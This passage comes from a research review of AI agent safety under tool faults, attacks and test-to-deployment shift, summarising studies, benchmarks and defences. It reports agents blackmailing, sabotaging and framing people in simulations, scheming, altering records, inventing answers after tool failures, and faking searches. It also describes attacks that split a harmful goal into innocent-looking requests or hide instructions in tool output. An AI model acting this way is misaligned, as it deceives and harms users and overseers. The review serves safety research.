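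Zhou and colleagues also ran part of the training themselves for one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. An existing version had practised tool calls by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 unaltered examples. The researchers repeated this training with the same code but used examples with altered wording, tool lists or descriptions, none of which contained a runtime error. This approach borrows from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world looks like one more variation.

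The retrained model lost 23.1 points to runtime errors instead of 31.5, which closes about 27% of the gap. It compares less favourably on accuracy itself than on these losses.

| Training of the 3B model | Unaltered tasks (%) | Misleading descriptions (%) | Runtime errors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model, no further training | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Imitating unaltered examples | 59.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
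| Reinforcement on unaltered examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement on altered examples | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

The original model already handled runtime errors better than the version trained on unaltered examples. Much of the 27% gain therefore comes from avoiding the harm that such training did, and the remaining gain of about 4 points over the original model could be chance. Training by imitation did far more harm. The resulting model almost never recovered from an error, presumably because its examples contained no errors.

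The benchmark scores accuracy, not safety, so a model earned full marks for repeating the correct call after an error and none for stopping. This was true even when the error was a refused authorisation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater persistence, and their failure counts support this. About 240 of the retrained model's failures came from giving up, down from 380, while about 462 came from making a wrong call, up from 428. In an agent that can delete volumes, more persistence could raise the unsafe action rate even as accuracy improves.

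### Learning when to stop

Lv and colleagues, in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, used imitation and reinforcement separately to train the same 7-billion-parameter model to look up places, telephone numbers and ticket prices in an invented database. When the task changed to medical registration, with the same underlying steps, the reinforcement-trained agent's accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 87.8%, while the imitation-trained agent's fell from 82.3% to 59.2%. When the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other, both agents lost more than half their accuracy. An agent that adapts to a new subject can evidently still fail when the order of its steps changes.

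Two of the tests relate more closely to safety. In one, a familiar tool's new description forbade its old use. Averaged over three tools, the rate of calls to the old tool was 3.7% for the original model, 3.8% after reinforcement and 17.7% after imitation. The original model's rate may be misleadingly low, because the model solved under 30% of the ordinary tasks and may often have failed before it needed the tool.

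In the other test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. The agent should have said that the task was impossible. The original model did so 12.2% of the time, but after imitation training it did so 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement-trained agents often acknowledged that the tool had failed, then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues think this is because their training rewarded answers and never included a task that had no answer.

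The researchers then altered about 30% of the imitation examples. Some now contained a recoverable error, some an error that made the task impossible, and some a renamed or reworded tool. After training on the resulting set, the agent correctly declined 99.6% of the impossible tasks. The researchers also tried each alteration separately.

| Alteration in the training examples | Impossible tasks declined (%) |
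|---|---:|
| None | 0.2 |
| Errors the agent can recover from | 1.7 |
| Renamed or reworded tools | 2.1 |
| Errors that make the task impossible | 99.2 |
| All three | 99.6 |

Learning to recover from errors taught the agent almost nothing about when to stop. The near-perfect score came from training on examples of the same kind of failure as the test, although Lv and colleagues generated them without looking at the test variations. This may still be good news for builders, because a known gap can be easy to fix. But the score gives little reason to expect that the agent will stop for a kind of danger missing from its training.

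### From file systems to eight other sets of tools

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* measures successful attacks in which a malicious user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. For example, the user asks for one function that returns a deletion command and another that returns the top-level directory, then asks the agent to run the two together. The proposed defence, ReDiR, leaves the agent's model unchanged and adds a small trained component. Before every action, this component condenses the whole history into eight vectors and feeds them to the model along with the text.

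The researchers stated each harmful goal openly to the same model and collected its safe responses. They then trained the component to produce those responses when the goal was scattered across the conversation. All the training attacks came from 55 file-system tasks. The test included 295 tasks with eight other sets of tools, among them databases, a command line, online shops and a code-hosting site. AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, provided a different kind of attack, in which the harmful instruction is hidden in data that a tool returns.

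| Model | Split requests, new tools: before (%) | After (%) | Hidden instructions: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 13.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 11.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

With new tools but the same kind of attack, ReDiR prevented roughly nine in ten otherwise successful attacks, or all of them for Ministral. Agents deliberately stopped in 86–98% of these runs, so the improvement wasn't just due to agents getting stuck. ReDiR also caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks. When the kind of attack changed, however, it prevented only 15–37% of otherwise successful attacks.

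Other defences may not show the same pattern. The researchers also trained MAGE, which uses a separate model to assess each action before the agent takes it, on the same 55 tasks. MAGE was weaker than ReDiR against split requests but cut successful attacks with hidden instructions to about 1% for all three models. It also made the agents less useful. Qwen's completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 83.5% to 69.1%. Some of MAGE's wider protection may therefore come from blocking more actions of every kind.

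### A habit of care, or overlap?

An agent that stays safe in a new environment may have learned a general habit, such as checking what an action will do before taking it. Or the new environment may resemble the old one in the respect that matters, even if the tools have different names. ReDiR's results fit the second explanation better, because the online shops were new to it but the way of splitting up a harmful request was not. Lv and colleagues' separate tests of each alteration also fit this explanation better.

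The best evidence that training can teach more general safe behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The team tested Claude Sonnet 4 in simulated situations where an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model did such things in 22% of runs. At the time, nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chats without tools. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant resisted lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the assistant resisted, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader assessment that the team had kept separate.

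The team then trained the model on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Training on three million tokens of these chats (a token is a word or part of one) matched the results of training on 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the model did better on the separate assessment. Overlap in tools or situations can't easily explain this. The model probably learned a way of reasoning about right and wrong that both the chats and the test require.

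Even so, the separate assessment covers a limited set of behaviours, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions it misses. In other simulated deployments, Anthropic has since found agents altering records and hiding a change to code. Advice about blackmail may also do little for an agent that trusts a false report of success, since that agent lacks correct information rather than moral restraint.

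Models can learn different lessons from the same training data, so inspecting the data won't settle which explanation is right. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

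The method also worked on a safety problem. The researchers trained two Qwen models on documents explaining a set of rules, then on chats that followed the rules. When the models acted as email agents with tools, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for the other. Training on the documents alone or the chats alone didn't bring the rates close to these levels.

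A test that separates care from overlap has to hold back a whole kind of danger, not just a set of tools. It also needs a second agent that trains on that danger directly, to show how much improvement was possible. Let $r_0$ be the unsafe action rate on the held-back danger without any safety training, $r_{\text{other}}$ the rate after training on other dangers, and $r_{\text{same}}$ the rate after an equal amount of training that includes the held-back one. The share of the possible improvement that carries over is

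$$\frac{r_0 - r_{\text{other}}}{r_0 - r_{\text{same}}}.$$

The share of the improvement that carries over to a kind of change left out of training would point to a general habit if it were near 1, and to overlap between the training and test environments if it were near 0. Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, but measured accuracy rather than unsafe actions. Their 3B model scored 18.8% on misleading tool descriptions after ordinary training, 23.0% after training on altered wording and tool lists, and 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions. Training without misleading descriptions therefore achieved about 37% of the improvement seen with them (4.2 of 11.5 percentage points). Nobody has published the equivalent figure for unsafe actions by an agent whose tools fail.

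For the incident agent, a researcher could train one version on error messages and old log readings, and another on those plus false reports of success, then test both on false reports from tools neither had used. Half the test cases should involve an unused volume that the agent may delete, because otherwise an agent that had stopped deleting anything would get a perfect score. A careful agent would check each volume's current state, delete the unused ones and leave the rest alone.

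## How can different agent designs be compared fairly?

The incident agent's builder has written two versions. When a restart returns an error, one retries immediately, while the other first reads the state of the service. If the second version makes fewer unsafe deletions, reading the state first may be the reason. But if it also runs on a newer model or has more time, the builder can't tell which difference helped. Any comparison of agent designs has this problem, because a design includes everything the builder can vary: the model, control loop, prompts, retry rules and any checks before actions.

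### Holding the rest fixed

Both designs should attempt the same tasks with the same permissions, scheduled faults, random seeds and budgets. The protocol in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also gives every method the same underlying model, the same amount of memory and the same access to any checking tool. It forbids building prompts or memories from the test tasks, and it uses a separate table for methods that need a larger budget.

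The rule about test tasks is easy to break. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, tested six models on imitation email, calendar, document and chat services. One design element was a prompt with ten rules, which the team wrote after studying failures in 1,200 pilot runs of 40 tasks. The final benchmark has 44 tasks, which likely include the pilot tasks. If so, the prompt would probably help less on new tasks than it did in the test.

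Equal budgets can also be hard to define, because a limit may apply to calls, text or minutes. An agent that checks before acting uses some of its calls for checking and has fewer left for the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing extra retries or a longer prompt as separate designs, so that nobody credits their effect to the check. It also recommends comparing designs only on tasks where the component being tested had a real chance to help. For a check on deletions, the researcher should choose those tasks in advance, because the check may affect whether the agent reaches a deletion.

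*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models' direct answers with their answers through three scaffolds (software that organises a model's work). Each scaffold has its own prompts, so the results show the effect of the whole package. They can help a builder choose between finished products, but they don't show which part of a scaffold to copy.

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that differed in little besides their interface. All the agents used the same model to configure a computer network, with the same task and the same view of the network. One interface was a raw command line, and another accepted only structured requests, which it validated and could undo. On one task, the command-line agent failed with all six fault seeds and the structured-request agent succeeded with all six. If the interfaces were equally good, six pairs with different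 outcomes would all favour the same interface only about 3% of the time ($2/2^6$).

However, this comparison couldn't show which interface was safer. No agent damaged another customer's service through any interface, because the network isolated customers from each other. A safety comparison needs an environment in which the unsafe action is possible.

Changing one element at a time can also miss elements that work only together. For example, taking a fresh reading might help only if the agent is also allowed to wait for a slow service to update. Testing all combinations of four on-or-off elements takes 16 versions. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used eight, chosen so that each element's average effect could be separated from the joint effect of any two elements.

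### When a design's effect depends on the shift

Let $R_{d,P}$ and $R_{d,Q}$ be the unsafe action rates of design $d$ under reference and shifted conditions. The interaction between design and shift is

$$I = (R_{B,Q} - R_{B,P}) - (R_{A,Q} - R_{A,P}).$$

If $I$ is zero, the shift raises both rates by the same number of points, so the gap between the designs is the same as under reference conditions. For the earlier Designs A and B, whose ranking reversed when the fault mix changed, $I$ is $1.05 - 6.8 = -5.75$ points.

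Detecting this interaction with 80% probability takes about 420 independent runs of each design in each condition, or roughly 1,700 in total. Interactions are often smaller than this one, and they take many runs to detect. If noise is equal in all four groups of runs, the standard error of $I$ is twice that of the average difference between the designs, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average difference of the same size. A significant difference under faults and a non-significant one without them are not enough to infer an interaction, since the two differences may be almost equal.

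Ranking designs by how much their unsafe rate rises after a shift can give a different order than ranking them by the shifted rate itself. Suppose Design C's unsafe rate rises from 10% to 11%, while Design D's rises from 1% to 4%. Design C changed less, but Design D is still much safer. Someone choosing an agent for the new conditions needs the shifted rate, because it indicates how dangerous the agent is there. The rise helps a builder judge how far to trust tests under reference conditions. Ratios can mislead even more, because Design D's rate quadrupled even though it is the safer design, and the ratio is undefined for a design that starts at zero. Reporting both rates for each design lets readers make any of these comparisons.

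Parts of a design can also interact. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness and found that the models' safety ranking changed substantially between harnesses. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, the harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. A model ranking from one harness may therefore not hold in another.

### Three frameworks and two model sizes

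The largest controlled comparison under tool faults used MCP-Injector, the program that intercepts tool calls. Iannillo and colleagues tested three agent frameworks, each with two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, under three conditions: no injector, an injector that passed every call through unchanged, and an injector that introduced faults from the mix based on bug reports. They ran 25 tasks with three seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,350 runs. Comparing the first two conditions showed no clear sign that the injector itself affected the agents.

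A language model scored the results from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs received zero. The average task score fell from 8.08 when the injector passed calls through to 3.23 when it injected faults. No fault fired in 55 of the 450 runs assigned to the fault condition. The agent called no tool in 29 of those runs, and the other 26 were assigned an intermittent fault that never occurred. Excluding all 55 increases the fall from 60% to 67%, but makes the comparison depend on which agents called tools.

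The experiment detected no benefit from model size. The model with 120 billion parameters kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the one with 20 billion. The estimated difference was −0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −39 to +37. Iannillo and colleagues say a modest effect remains possible, but an interval that wide also allows a large one. Under faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap was already there without faults. Nearly all the larger model's unfinished runs hit the 50-minute time limit. A time limit may restrict a larger model more, because it usually takes longer to produce the same amount of text.

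The evidence that frameworks differ is somewhat stronger, though still weak. LangChain lost 4.26 points to faults. Compared with LangChain, the plan-and-execute framework lost 0.93 more points (p = 0.048) and OpenAI's Agents SDK lost 0.84 more (p = 0.074). These p-values are not corrected for making two comparisons. The plan-and-execute agents also encountered far more faults. LangChain's smaller loss may be partly because its agents sometimes answered without using tools. Under faults, they gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from the tools in 14 of 150 runs, compared with four for plan-and-execute. One LangChain agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

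This experiment measured the quality and completion of tasks, not unsafe acts, and its scores can penalise caution. One agent scored zero on every measure after reporting that its map search wasn't working and offering to try another approach. After a failure, plan-and-execute agents tended to switch to another tool, while agents in the other two frameworks more often stopped using tools. Switching could be useful if the other tool is harmless but dangerous if it can delete a volume, so a safety test might rank the frameworks quite differently.

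### Checking whether an action already happened

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a way to prevent the duplicate actions described earlier, which happen when an agent retries a call that has already gone through. A wrapper, a layer of software around the tool, reads the state after an unclear reply and retries only if the action seems not to have happened. It also labels each request so that the tool can recognise a repeat.

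One small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, ran two simulated tasks 25 times per design at three fault levels. Both designs used the same sequence of seeds. The chance of a timeout after the request was sent was 5% at the low level, 20% at the medium and 35% at the high. The other faults also became more common at higher levels.

| Task | Fault level | Duplicates, immediate retry (%) | Duplicates, check first (%) | Success, immediate retry (%) | Success, check first (%) |
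|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| Activate a customer | Medium | 44 | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Activate a customer | High | 72 | 20 | 64 | 100 |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52 | 16 | 96 | 96 |
| Record an invoice | High | 76 | 20 | 96 | 100 |

The invoice task shows why success can't be used to measure safety. At the high fault level, the agent that retried immediately succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%. Checking first reduced duplicates in every row, although the reductions for customer activation at the low and medium levels are not quite statistically significant. Some of the remaining duplicates probably occurred when the check read an old state, since the simulator sometimes showed updates late.

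Averaged over the two tasks, checking prevented duplicates in 26% of runs at the low fault level and 54% at the high level. This 28-point interaction has a standard error of about 10 points, assuming the runs are independent. A check that prevents a fixed share of duplicates will prevent more of them when faults are more common, so the interaction doesn't show that the check works better on each fault at the high level.

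The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prompt told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out the labels. An agent without those instructions might sometimes check on its own. In a separate experiment on customer activation at the medium fault level, the baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, compared with 84% in the table. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues attribute the difference to a different run configuration and warn against comparing the two experiments directly.

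### Checking what the agent is about to do

RAIL Guard addresses a different problem, in which the agent proposes an action it shouldn't take at all. Its developers, Verma and colleagues, tested it with four models on the same 400 scenarios. A text check evaluates what the agent writes and can stop its tool call. A pre-action check evaluates the proposed call, including the tool, its arguments and the context. The last version also lets the agent revise its plan after a block. The table gives the percentage of unsafe calls that went through.

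| Model | No check | Text check | Pre-action check | Pre-action check and revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Average | 10.6 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 |

Both versions of the pre-action check were significantly safer than no check, while the text check's difference from no check was just short of significant (p = 0.060). But comparing the pre-action and text checks directly gave p = 0.744, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about which is safer overall. Every model's rate is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests that each was calculated from 250 scenarios rather than 400, perhaps those in which an unsafe action was possible.

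The best check depended on the model. For Claude, the text check let through 2.4% and the pre-action check 6.8%. Verma and colleagues attribute this difference to Claude's tendency to refuse in text and then make no call. But if Claude makes no call, the pre-action check has nothing to stop, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The checks barely affected how many legitimate tasks the agents completed here, which was 70.2% with no check and 71.3% with the most elaborate one. With the most elaborate check, unsafe calls fell from 21.5% to 10.5% in file and database work, but only from 21.5% to 16.5% in system administration, the incident agent's field.

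### The price of caution

Caution had a larger downside in a robot experiment. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compared safety filters for a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Each filter used a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's next action. When the prediction looked dangerous, the filter replaced the action with a safer one. Cao and Bansal counted successes, failures and incompletions separately, where an incompletion is an episode that ends with the task unfinished but nothing broken.

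Cao and Bansal then disturbed the world model by changing the time step of its predictions or feeding it old camera images. Under these shifts, a filter called UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe, had the fewest failures. But it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the safer behaviour until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's own filter, which becomes more cautious as the world model's recent predictions prove wrong, had the highest success rate under the shifts but more failures than UNISafe. Without the added shifts, their filter had the fewest failures, so the ranking by failures alone also depended on the conditions.

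Cao and Bansal argue that stalling is less harmful than failing, because the robot can resume later. That is reasonable for a robot handling a vase, but an incident agent that stalls leaves the shop offline.

A test can also hide this drawback. In another experiment, a real robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato into a bin, and the filters could intervene. UNISafe didn't stall in this experiment. Cao and Bansal attribute this to the use of recordings, because UNISafe's interventions couldn't lead the arm into one new situation after another.

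### Safety against usefulness

Plotting each design's unsafe action rate $U$ against the share $S$ of authorised tasks it completes makes these trade-offs visible. Design 1 dominates Design 2 if

$$U_1 \le U_2 \quad\text{and}\quad S_1 \ge S_2,$$

with at least one of the inequalities strict. A builder who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose a dominated design. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto frontier. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter are both candidates for it, because one failed less and the other succeeded more.

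The separate experiment on verified tool calls contains a surprising case of dominance.

| Design | Success (%) | Duplicates (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retry immediately | 58 | 42 |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72 | 28 |
| Check and never retry | 80 | 20 |

On these figures, the agent that never retries dominates both others, including the one that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose. The gap between the two checking designs could be chance, but it could also arise because retrying gives a tool another opportunity to fail. Before calling one design dominant, a researcher should check that the differences on both measures are larger than their margins of error.

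A design can be on the frontier without being useful. An agent that does nothing is on it unless another design completes some tasks without any unsafe actions. Choosing among the designs on the frontier requires a limit on the unsafe rate, like the one Yang and colleagues use.

High usefulness doesn't guarantee safety either. *V³AST-Bench* pairs its attacks with harmless versions of the same tasks. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed 97.2% of the harmless versions in the same harness, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points, so the safer model is the better choice on these two measures. In *ClawsBench*, five models in one harness completed 53–63% of ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7–23% of safety tests, with no consistent relation between task completion and unsafe behavior.

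One design may dominate another under one mix of faults but not under a different mix. A builder who can't predict the mix can compare the designs on each type of fault separately. If one design is at least as safe and at least as useful as the other under every type, and safer or more useful under at least one type, it dominates under any mix that includes that type, because both designs' overall rates are averages with the same weights. Design B doesn't pass this test against Design A because it acts unsafely more often after loud errors.

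### One agent or a team

Replacing one agent with a team is a larger design change, and it can reduce safety even when every member runs on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender, and the score was the share of its recommendations that weren't misinformation.

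| Model | Team's safety deficit, sepsis (points) | Team's safety deficit, news (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest deficit on one task and the smallest on the other. So a builder can't predict a team's behavior from tests of its model alone, or from the team's results on another task.

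These scores measure the programs the agents built, not unsafe tool calls, and a lower score partly reflects a different choice between safety and cost. The instructions asked for at least 95% of sepsis cases caught at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, because treating enough patients to reach the first would cost at least about $1,445 per patient on average. Nearly every gain in safety raised the cost, so one design could rarely beat another on both. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because one agent sees the whole problem.

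Several of their proposed fixes add words about safety to the team's prompts, which might make any agent more careful. To keep the comparison fair, they also ran a single agent with a similar safety reminder and checked whether each fix brought the team into the range of the single agent with and without the reminder.

Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were prompted to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable fix combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, with a written safety specification from the manager. Averaged over the models, this raised the team's sepsis score by 32 points, compared with a 24-point advantage for a single agent, and its news score by 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. The safety lead alone raised the score by 26 points on sepsis but only 1.5 on news, so its effect depended heavily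 on the task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the deficit to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. They used a language model to check the records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage on sepsis from 24 points to 4, but on news only from 12.4 to 10.4. They assigned the team structures but not the behaviours, so this analysis can't prove that more testing would have closed the gap.

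*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested whether a better model removes the deficit. It compared how upgrading from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 affected single agents and teams. On sepsis, the upgrade cut the team's deficit from 15.4 points to 0.7. On news, it made single agents and teams safer by the same 21 points, so a 14-point deficit remained. The later study found larger sepsis deficits with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which suggests that such an improvement may not last, although the teams in the two studies worked differently. The earlier study found no general deficit with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini, and the later one tested only Claude models, so nobody yet knows whether a safety lead would help teams built on other models.

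## How well do rates from synthetic environments predict rates in deployment?

Suppose the switching tool falsely reports success in 500 test episodes, and the incident agent deletes a disk in use in 100 of them. Its builder could make three claims about the agent's real work. The first is that such deletions can happen, and one convincing episode is enough to show this. The second is that this agent is more dangerous than one that made only 50 deletions in the same test, which is true only if the two agents keep their order outside the test. The third is that the agent will delete a disk in use in 20% of the cases where a real tool falsely reports success, which is true only if the rate is the same in deployment as in the test.

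Few studies directly check whether rates from synthetic environments predict rates in deployment. Li and colleagues, who surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks, write that researchers do not validate benchmark results against data on real incidents. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons between benchmarks, from natural faults replayed in a test, and from OpenAI's forecasts of its own models' behaviour.

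### Showing that a failure can happen

A single deletion in a test proves that the agent can delete a disk in those circumstances, but they may not arise in deployment. If the agent deleted the disk because the designers forgot to link the disk to the shop in their database, the episode is mostly evidence of a bug in the environment. Reading the recorded episodes as well as the score, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends, can expose such bugs. It can also show when a test makes an agent look less dangerous than it is, for example because a limit on the amount of text the agent may process stopped a simulated cyberattack halfway.

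A test can be good evidence that a failure is possible but useless for predicting how often it will happen. Li and colleagues cite an experiment on scheming (agents covertly pursuing their own goals) in which removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Agents schemed in both versions, but neither rate would be a sensible forecast for a company whose agents have different tools.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 provides the clearest case of a failure that appeared both in simulation and in deployment. The model sometimes used a web browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked back at simulated conversations with this model and concluded that an automated audit would have found the behaviour before release. They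 describe this as limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. The evidence is also limited because they already knew which behaviour to look for.

### Rankings from different benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. The table gives unsafe scores, in percent, for seven of the models.

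| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 50 | 0 | 39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. The researchers measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would give an average W of 0.25, so these rankings agreed less than random ones usually do.

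Li and colleagues say that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory conclusions about safety, but most of these differences aren't contradictions, because the benchmarks measure different risks. A model that refuses to help a fraudster may still obey an instruction hidden in an email, and both results can be correct. Ten of the eleven models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it contributed almost nothing to the ranking. That doesn't explain the lack of agreement, because the published scores on the other three benchmarks give a W of about 0.19, below the average of 0.33 for random orderings.

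GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed every hidden instruction in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test the same risk. Differences in attack wording or tool design may explain this, or one of the setups may have been faulty. Li and colleagues take the AgentDojo scores as genuine, partly because models ranked similarly across its banking, travel, office and chat settings (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92). However, an error in the software these settings share would affect all four alike. The correlations do suggest that a ranking can hold across subject areas when the risk and the test software stay the same.

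Comparisons of a dozen models can also mislead by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) first found that, among seven models, those that refused more harmful tasks in AgentHarm were worse at recognising harmless episodes in R-Judge, a test in which models judge recorded behaviour (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

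Tests of similar behaviour agreed better. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models after Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' general knowledge. Someone choosing an agent that must cope with false reports of success should therefore look for rankings from tests that include such reports, and give little weight to a general safety score.

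### Injected and natural faults

Agreement between two benchmarks still doesn't show that either predicts what happens in deployment. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) comes closer to testing this by comparing faults that researchers injected with faults that occurred naturally. Its agents investigate an error in a database, such as a revenue figure that is slightly too low, and name the table or calculation that caused it. The natural faults come from past incidents that the team could reproduce and whose known fix removed the problem.

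The first comparison used three models and ten natural incidents, with two attempts per incident. The second used three newer models and about 40 incidents. The table shows how often each model found the cause.

| Comparison | Model | Injected faults (%) | Natural faults (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | GPT-5 | 43 | 70 |
| First | GPT-5 mini | 19 | 45 |
| First | GPT-4o mini | 11 | 10 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 97.4 |
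| Second | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Second | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 0.0 |

The models kept the same ranking in both comparisons, even though the natural and injected faults in the first had no types in common. Almost all the natural faults were logic mistakes that raised no error, while the injected ones included duplicated records and renamed columns, many of which raised errors.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that rankings carry over to deployment. Three models would keep their order by chance one time in six, and these models differ so much in ability that almost any test might rank them the same way. Two versions of the incident agent that differ only in their retry rules would be much harder to rank. Correct diagnosis is also a skill, and an agent's skill may carry over more reliably than its restraint.

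Rates on injected faults predicted rates on natural faults poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on natural faults than on injected ones, while DeepSeek V4 Flash found the cause in two out of five cases with injected faults but only one out of twenty with natural ones. No single correction could turn the injected rates into the natural ones, because the changes went in opposite directions. Reweighting could not do so in the first comparison either, because the two sets had no fault types in common. Kwok and colleagues say that their injected faults broaden the benchmark's coverage but do not match the natural distribution.

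### Forecasting from real conversations

OpenAI has checked forecast rates against what its models did after release. Its method starts from real conversations, so it has an advantage over a wholly synthetic environment. Williams and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
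2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a language model as judge to count each known kind. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, from sexual content to lying about what a tool returned. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the most demanding test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. They were not made entirely before the model's release, though, because the researchers improved the simulation and revised the forecasts afterwards. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

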